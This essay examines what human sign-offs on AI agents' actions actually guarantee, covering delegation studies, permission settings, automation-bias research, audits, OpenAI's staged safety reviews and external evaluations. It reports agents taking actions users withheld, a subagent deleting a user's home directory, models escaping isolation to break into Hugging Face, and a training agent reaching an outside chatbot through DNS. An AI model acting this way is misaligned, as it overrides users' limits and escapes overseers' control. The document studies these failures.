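According to *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an agent can verify which agent sent it a request without learning whether the request is within the authority granted earlier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the link to the user disappears when a coordinating agent summarizes a task and passes part of it to a subagent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The log shows a valid credential even if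 the user never authorized the action.

A permission can also outlast the user's consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a user withdraws consent partway through a delegated job, another agent may continue anyway, and outside companies may already have stored the user's data.

### How often delegation breaks a restriction

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this problem with 600 simulated office tasks. In each task, the user asked for some work and reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, one user asked the agents to check and prepare pending supplier payments but not to issue any until the user agreed, although the agents had a tool that could issue them. Nobody attacked the system or hid instructions in it, so any violation came from the agents' ordinary attempts to finish the job.

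The table gives averages across five AI models. Some entries are worked out from the results for each model.

| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Agents working as equals | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors directing workers, all versions | 11.7% | 97.1% |
| Supervisors directing workers, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
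| Supervisors directing workers, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Supervisors made the agents more productive and much more likely to do something the user had withheld permission for. Adding more agents at the same level did not raise the rate of these actions, so the number of agents doesn't explain the increase. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, and the experiment can't separate those effects from the effect of depth.

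When a restriction weakened or disappeared before reaching the agent doing the work, this happened at the first handoff in more than 70% of cases, when the lead agent restated the task and left out or softened what the user had reserved. The same thing happened in the migration example when the first agent turned "read it, thanks" into "plan reviewed".

Whether a lost restriction leads to harm depends on which model receives the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often weakened or dropped the restriction when it led a team, but all-Sol teams took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks under supervisors. When Sol directed workers using the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate rose to 24.9%. All-Nano teams averaged about 9.4%, so the mixed teams did worse than either. Companies have a financial reason to build mixed teams, and a safety test of the expensive model alone would not reveal the problem.

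Lost wording explains only some of the violations, though. With the model Qwen3.7 Plus and three levels of supervisors, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the restriction had weakened or disappeared in only 1.3%. An AI model judged whether the restriction had been lost, and in a comparison with human ratings it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the difference. In most of these tasks, the restriction apparently reached the agent that broke it, so repeating it at every handoff would not be enough to prevent the violations.

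A check outside the chain of agents worked better. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent turn the user's original request into a rule for each tool, and a program compared every pending action with those rules. The check reduced reserved actions in all six combinations of models they tested, but lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. They also tried passing the rules from agent to agent, which each agent could narrow but not widen. That stopped the violations but cut completion by up to 36.3 points, because agents handed down fewer permissions than the work required.

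In the main tests of both designs, software approved every action that needed the user's confirmation, so a real company's results would also depend on how carefully people answered those requests. Xu and colleagues did not test coding agents, but they describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had never authorized.

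These checks also depend on one organization controlling the whole pipeline. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when agents belong to different companies, no company can impose its controls on all of them. A supplier's agent that receives "approved order" may have no access to the customer's original words.

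### One click for every future action

Users also stretch their own approvals in advance by granting standing permissions, which let an agent repeat a type of action without asking. Suppose a developer allows Python on Monday so that the agent can run a test. On Friday, the same rule lets the agent run a Python script it wrote that empties a database table. A log entry of "allowed by user rule" would be accurate, although the developer had only a test in mind.

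Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show how common such permissions are in Claude Code.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users whose rule allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Other users whose rule allowed everything run through a program such as Python or Node | 43% |
| Users who had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
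| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks turned off | 25% |

If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed almost any command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who turned off all checks with people who may have clicked "don't ask again" once, for a harmless command. It also doesn't measure how often the permissions led to damage.

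The broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, perhaps months after the task that prompted them.

Some developers may want software to learn such rules from a user's past clicks. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, so a long run of "Allow" clicks may reflect habit more than preference. The study concludes that repeated clicks alone should not count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

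Agents tend to interpret refusals too narrowly, even when they stretch an approval to cover a whole class of future actions. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a file with one command, the agent may treat the refusal as applying only to that command.

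### Whether a second person checks less

The evidence so far in this section comes from agent systems, where researchers have measured how a classifier misreads consent, how delegation breaks restrictions and how many users grant standing permissions. The idea that people check an agent's work less carefully after seeing a colleague's approval is an inference from other settings, mainly flight simulators, inspection tasks and hospitals.

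Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. A second reviewer has an obvious reason to do this, since someone else has apparently done the work already.

Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment, which also tested training and the "Verify" label, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs (Skitka et al., 2000, *Automation bias and errors*). In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and also worked through multiplication problems. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Skitka et al. found that having a second person made no detectable difference to either number.

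Those averages mean that crews followed about 54% of the wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had independently followed wrong instructions at that rate, and either could have prevented the mistake, the pairs would have followed only about 29%. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would very likely have detected an improvement that large. But social loafing may not be why it didn't appear. The multiplication problems took up some of the second student's attention, as a reviewer's other work would, and both students saw the same faulty advice.

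*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied how people inspect work that a machine has apparently already checked. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but it missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

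Both groups searched about the same area in about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a second check may be relaxed even when the approval log shows a normal review time. The result is tentative because it comes from a small group and only five defects, and the researchers did not measure attention directly.

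Other experiments are more encouraging. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find a rare letter in noisy images, a task modelled on reading mammograms. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person and an expected 64% for two independent searches.

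In a follow-up experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine remaining targets on average, close to the 3.21 found by people working alone. Two people's combined results came to 6.06. Second inspectors still found many targets that the first had missed, despite working faster.

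Cymek describes an older experiment that is closer to reviewing a plan or a code change. People checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer had been very reliable, but not when the earlier reviewer had been less reliable. A respected engineer's approval may therefore weaken the next review the most.

### Double-checks of medication

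Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Each nurse may work out the dose separately, or one may tell the other the answer and ask for confirmation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, warns that a record of a completed double-check does not show that the nurses checked independently or thought about what they were checking.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* reports that hospital staff in a simulation of giving opioid drugs to patients completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. Checking the dose was the most common, at 48%, and fewer than 30% completed any other step. No real patient was at risk, so staff may do better on a ward. But if a hospital's form had only one box for "double-checked", a nurse could tick it after completing one step or all seven.

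The effect of double-checking on patients is uncertain. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links it to a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks lead to fewer medication errors than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define or measure independent checking, so they can't show whether independent checks fail or staff rarely perform them.

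### When two sign-offs count twice

Cymek gives the calculation that makes a second sign-off attractive. If inspectors work independently and each finds 70% of faults, a second inspector finds 70% of what the first missed, which raises the total to 91%. A third raises it to 97.3% in the same way.

For approvals, let *r* be the first reviewer's catch rate and *q* the share of the remaining dangerous requests that the second reviewer refuses. Together they catch

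*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

The second reviewer's overall catch rate doesn't appear in this formula. A second reviewer who refuses 70% of all dangerous requests adds nothing if the first reviewer already refuses the same 70%.

| Dangerous requests refused by the second reviewer, among those the first approved | Combined catch rate if the first reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 91% |
| 35% | 80.5% |
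| 5% | 71.5% |
| None | 70% |

The 5% row is close to what Anthropic's testers achieved on the dangerous commands that its classifier had allowed. The testers had not seen the classifier's decisions, so those decisions can't have made them less careful. More likely, some commands are hard for both people and classifiers to recognize as dangerous, so reviewers who work separately can still miss the same ones.

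Reviewers can also share a source of error. In the invented migration, a database owner and an engineering manager might each read the plan carefully and approve it without speaking to each other. Neither has a reason to object, because the plan includes a backup and they haven't seen the script, which leaves it out. Since both approvals are based on the same document, a third person who read it would add little.

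To make a second sign-off count, a company could hide the first decision until the second reviewer has answered, as in Cymek's more successful experiment. It could also give the reviewers different evidence, so that one reads the script and the other tests whether the backup restores. Both measures take time, and two independent reviewers will also raise more false alarms. Pairs in Cymek's experiment averaged 3.0 false alarms over the session, compared with 1.6 for one person.

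A team can measure whether two reviewers are independent enough by giving both the same known-bad requests. Airports already insert fake threats into baggage X-rays, although they do it to keep screeners alert. If each reviewer misses 30% of the planted requests and their errors are independent, only about 9% should get past both. If 25% get past both, the second sign-off raises the catch rate only from 70% to 75%.

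## How auditors, developers and the public read a sign-off

A team can find out how good its own reviewers are by planting test requests. Customers, investors and regulators usually can't do this, so they have to rely on a published statement that someone reviewed the work. Accountants call the resulting misunderstanding the audit expectation gap, which is the difference between what a financial auditor's opinion states and what its readers believe it guarantees.

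### What an audit opinion promises

An auditor who signs a clean opinion states that a company's accounts are fair in all material respects under the accounting rules the company uses. "Material" means important enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors usually test a sample of transactions, so small errors can remain. The auditor doesn't promise that the company is free of fraud or will survive the year. But readers have some reason to expect help with both, because auditing standards require auditors to look for fraud large enough to distort the accounts and for signs that the company may fail.

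Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which international standards describe as a high level but not a guarantee. In a review, which gives limited assurance, the accountant mainly questions managers and compares figures, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. The value of that report depends on how hard the accountant looked, as with the Linux kernel's Reviewed-by tag. The operator who wrote "read it, thanks" in the invented migration gave neither kind of assurance, because they reported no checks and reached no conclusion.

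Brenda Porter measured the expectation gap in New Zealand in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993). She asked auditors, company officers, financial professionals and members of the public which duties auditors have, how well they perform them and which duties they should have. About 50% of the gap came from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but the law and professional standards did not require. Unreasonable expectations made up 34%, and poor performance of existing duties made up the other 16%.

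On these figures, correcting the public's unreasonable expectations would have closed only about a third of the gap. The same may be true of sign-offs on agents' work. A customer who takes "human-approved" to mean that someone read the script has a reasonable expectation, and the company could close that part of the gap by having someone read it.

Standard-setters have tried longer audit reports that explain what auditors do, with mixed results. Monroe and Woodliff found in Australia in 1994 that longer wording removed some differences between auditors' and readers' beliefs but created new ones. In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Gold, Gronewold and Pott gave auditors, financial analysts and students in Germany either a full report with explanations or the opinion alone. The explanations did not narrow the gap. One possible reason is that regular readers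 skip them because they are nearly the same in every report.

### What Americans think drug approval means

The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. An approved drug may still have serious side effects and may help only modestly. Schwartz and Woloshin (2011), in *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public*, surveyed 2,944 American adults online and found that 39% thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects.

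Schwartz and Woloshin then asked the participants to choose between a cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol, and between a new heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. A randomly chosen group read a brief explanation that better test results don't always mean better health, and that the dangers of a new drug can take years to emerge. Another group read the explanation along with advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

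| Group | Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | Chose the older heartburn drug |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 34% |
| Explanation | 71% | 53% |
| Explanation and advice | 71% | 53% |

The explanation shifted choices by 12 and 19 percentage points, and the advice had no additional effect. Almost half of the people who read the explanation still preferred the new heartburn drug. The choices were also hypothetical, and a better choice doesn't prove that someone understands what approval means.

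The explanation may have worked better than the paragraphs in the audit reports because it concerned a decision the reader was about to make. If so, a company could put a sentence such as "One person read the plan, but nobody reviewed the script" beside the label "human-approved". A definition in a separate policy document would probably reach fewer readers. Nobody has tested this with agent logs.

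### Asking, noticing and preventing harm

Lower cholesterol is a stand-in for what patients care about, which is avoiding a heart attack. AI developers' figures on user confirmation can likewise be a stand-in for safety.

Developers publish system cards for many new models, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's January 2025 card for the browser agent Operator lists user confirmation as a safeguard, as does its July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, which can also operate a browser. In a test of Operator across 607 tasks in 20 categories, the model asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. For confirmation to prevent a harmful action, the agent has to ask, the person has to notice the danger and refuse, and the software has to block the action. The 92% covers only the first step, which is convenient to measure because the developer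 doesn't need to recruit any users.

Let *a* be the share of harmful actions about which the agent asks, *r* the catch rate among those requests and *s* the share of refusals that the software obeys. Confirmation then stops this share of harmful actions:

*a* × *r* × *s*

The table combines Operator's 92% with catch rates from the studies described earlier, on the assumption that the software obeys every refusal. The figures come from different products and tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

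| Source of the catch rate | Dangerous requests refused | Harmful actions stopped if the agent asks 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 41.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 75.8% | 69.7% |

With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, an agent that asked every time would stop 13.6% of harmful actions, a gain of about one percentage point. Doubling the reviewers' catch rate instead would add 12.5 points. Making the agent ask more often (raising *a*) could even make things worse if the extra prompts cause approval fatigue.

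The last step can fail as well, as it did in four of the n8n workflows that Deng and colleagues replayed.

To show that confirmation reduces harm, a developer would have to compare the harm that occurs with and without it when similar users do similar work. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions came closest, but its users had chosen their own mode. The comparison would also have to include changes in how companies use the agent. If managers give it access to customer accounts because "a person confirms everything", the extra access could cancel out the benefit, much as Green warned about government algorithms.

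### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

A company also has to decide whether to deploy a model at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company handles its most capable models from training to release. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after models in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped isolation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

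The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated environment | Alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring |
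| External deployment | Wide use by people and organizations | Alignment, automated classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research, so it keeps the model cut off from the internet. Once employees use the model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so much of the containment that justified the research stage is gone. A statement that a model "passed its safety review" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage the review covered.

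The reviewers' evidence also changes between internal deployment and public release. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Some tests replay records of earlier work in Codex. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on Auto-review, so OpenAI doesn't rely only on staff to notice a risky command. Before public release, the company runs more tests and publishes a system card, and outside organizations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use.

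A sign-off can involve several groups whose approvals mean different things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A press release that described a model as "approved by the Safety Advisory Group" would confuse the group's expert judgment with the leaders' authorization.

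Under the framework, OpenAI also won't deploy models that reach the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Someone who signs off under this standard accepts that some risk remains and judges it small enough. A customer who reads the sign-off as "no serious risk" makes the same mistake as the people who thought the FDA approved only drugs without serious side effects.

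### What a signature on a safety case asserts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that aviation's rigour is hard to match.

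A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the proposed process:

1. The safety case covers the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
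4. If a new problem could undermine the case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them. If reviewers follow them, their signatures will be closer to an endorsement of safety than almost any other approval discussed so far. Under the rules, the risks and evidence are written down, a colleague argues the other side, and the signers can refuse, whereas Jeffrey Stephan had no comparable process when he signed foreclosure affidavits.

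A signature would mean that the reviewer found the argument good enough for a particular training run to start or continue. It would not mean that the model is ready for employees or the public, since those stages have their own reviews. It also would not mean that the evidence meets the standards of a nuclear plant, which OpenAI doesn't claim.

An unused veto doesn't show whether a leader studied the safety case or never opened it, unless each reviewer has to write down what they examined and why they agreed. Reviewers may also have mixed motives, because a head of research presumably wants the run to succeed. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to counter this by making the senior leaders in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and including safety in performance reviews. They also call for giving auditors enough access to check the case.

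One incident shows how a safety case could fail after everyone has signed it. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a badly configured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. If a safety case had assumed that agents in that environment couldn't reach the internet, every reviewer could have read it carefully and signed in good faith, and their approval would still have depended on a false assumption. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers, and can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A new safety case would have to examine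 those measures, because the old signatures would predate them.

### How outside evaluators limit their statements

Readers may give more weight to a review by outsiders, so evaluators have reason to state what their involvement doesn't mean. In March 2023, the GPT-4 system card thanked more than 50 experts for red-teaming, or trying to make the model misbehave, but added that their participation was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". The card also noted that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR, had tested earlier versions of GPT-4, not the final one. A reader who saw only the list of names could have missed both limits.

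METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication, because the evaluators had seen sensitive information. That approval concerned what METR could publish and didn't make its findings more likely to be right.

The latest arrangements give evaluators more access and come with longer lists of conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

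- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Even if Apollo confirmed all four, readers would learn little from its finding about whether a criminal could misuse the model or a user would notice a bad approval prompt.

Apollo promises to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, "including questions we couldn't assess". Listing those questions is especially useful because readers can't otherwise tell which questions the evaluators answered and which they never reached. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless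 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

The other assessors have different tasks. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. "OpenAI works with four independent assessors" is true, but a reader could easily think four organizations judged the same model and found it safe.

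Critics also doubt that the access is deep enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four evaluators seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Employees can point out problems that evaluators didn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

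### Assurance levels that expire

A standard scale would make these differences easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which resemble the limited and reasonable assurance that accountants give.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information and the company's own statements | Possible already |
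| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs and interviews across several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models, with authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, with checks for active deception | Not yet feasible |

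Apollo's pilot seems to fall between the first two levels. It lasted four months and included access to unreleased models and training data, which goes beyond a typical AAL-1 audit, but AAL-2 also calls for a broader look at the company's practices. At both levels, auditors may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception.

The scale could create its own expectation gap. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, that conclusion could be that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertised "AAL-2 audited" without the findings would encourage customers to read the number as a safety grade.

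A favourable finding can also mislead if readers apply it too widely. Auditors might find that a company's flagship product is well controlled without examining an internal tool that has broader permissions. Components that are safe alone can also be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that chains many tool calls. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including who makes its safety decisions. Some of them work at Apollo, METR and Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for audits. They include a disclaimer that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper, or endorsement by the author's employer.

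An accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days, because developers change the system's instructions, tools and filters even when the model stays the same. The audit reports in the German experiment didn't address this problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. An audit would then state its conditions, as Zhao requires of an auditable claim. For example, a finding from an audit of Claude Code in July 2026 might have assumed that users approve most shell commands themselves. That assumption would have failed when auto mode became the default in August, and the finding should have lapsed the same day.
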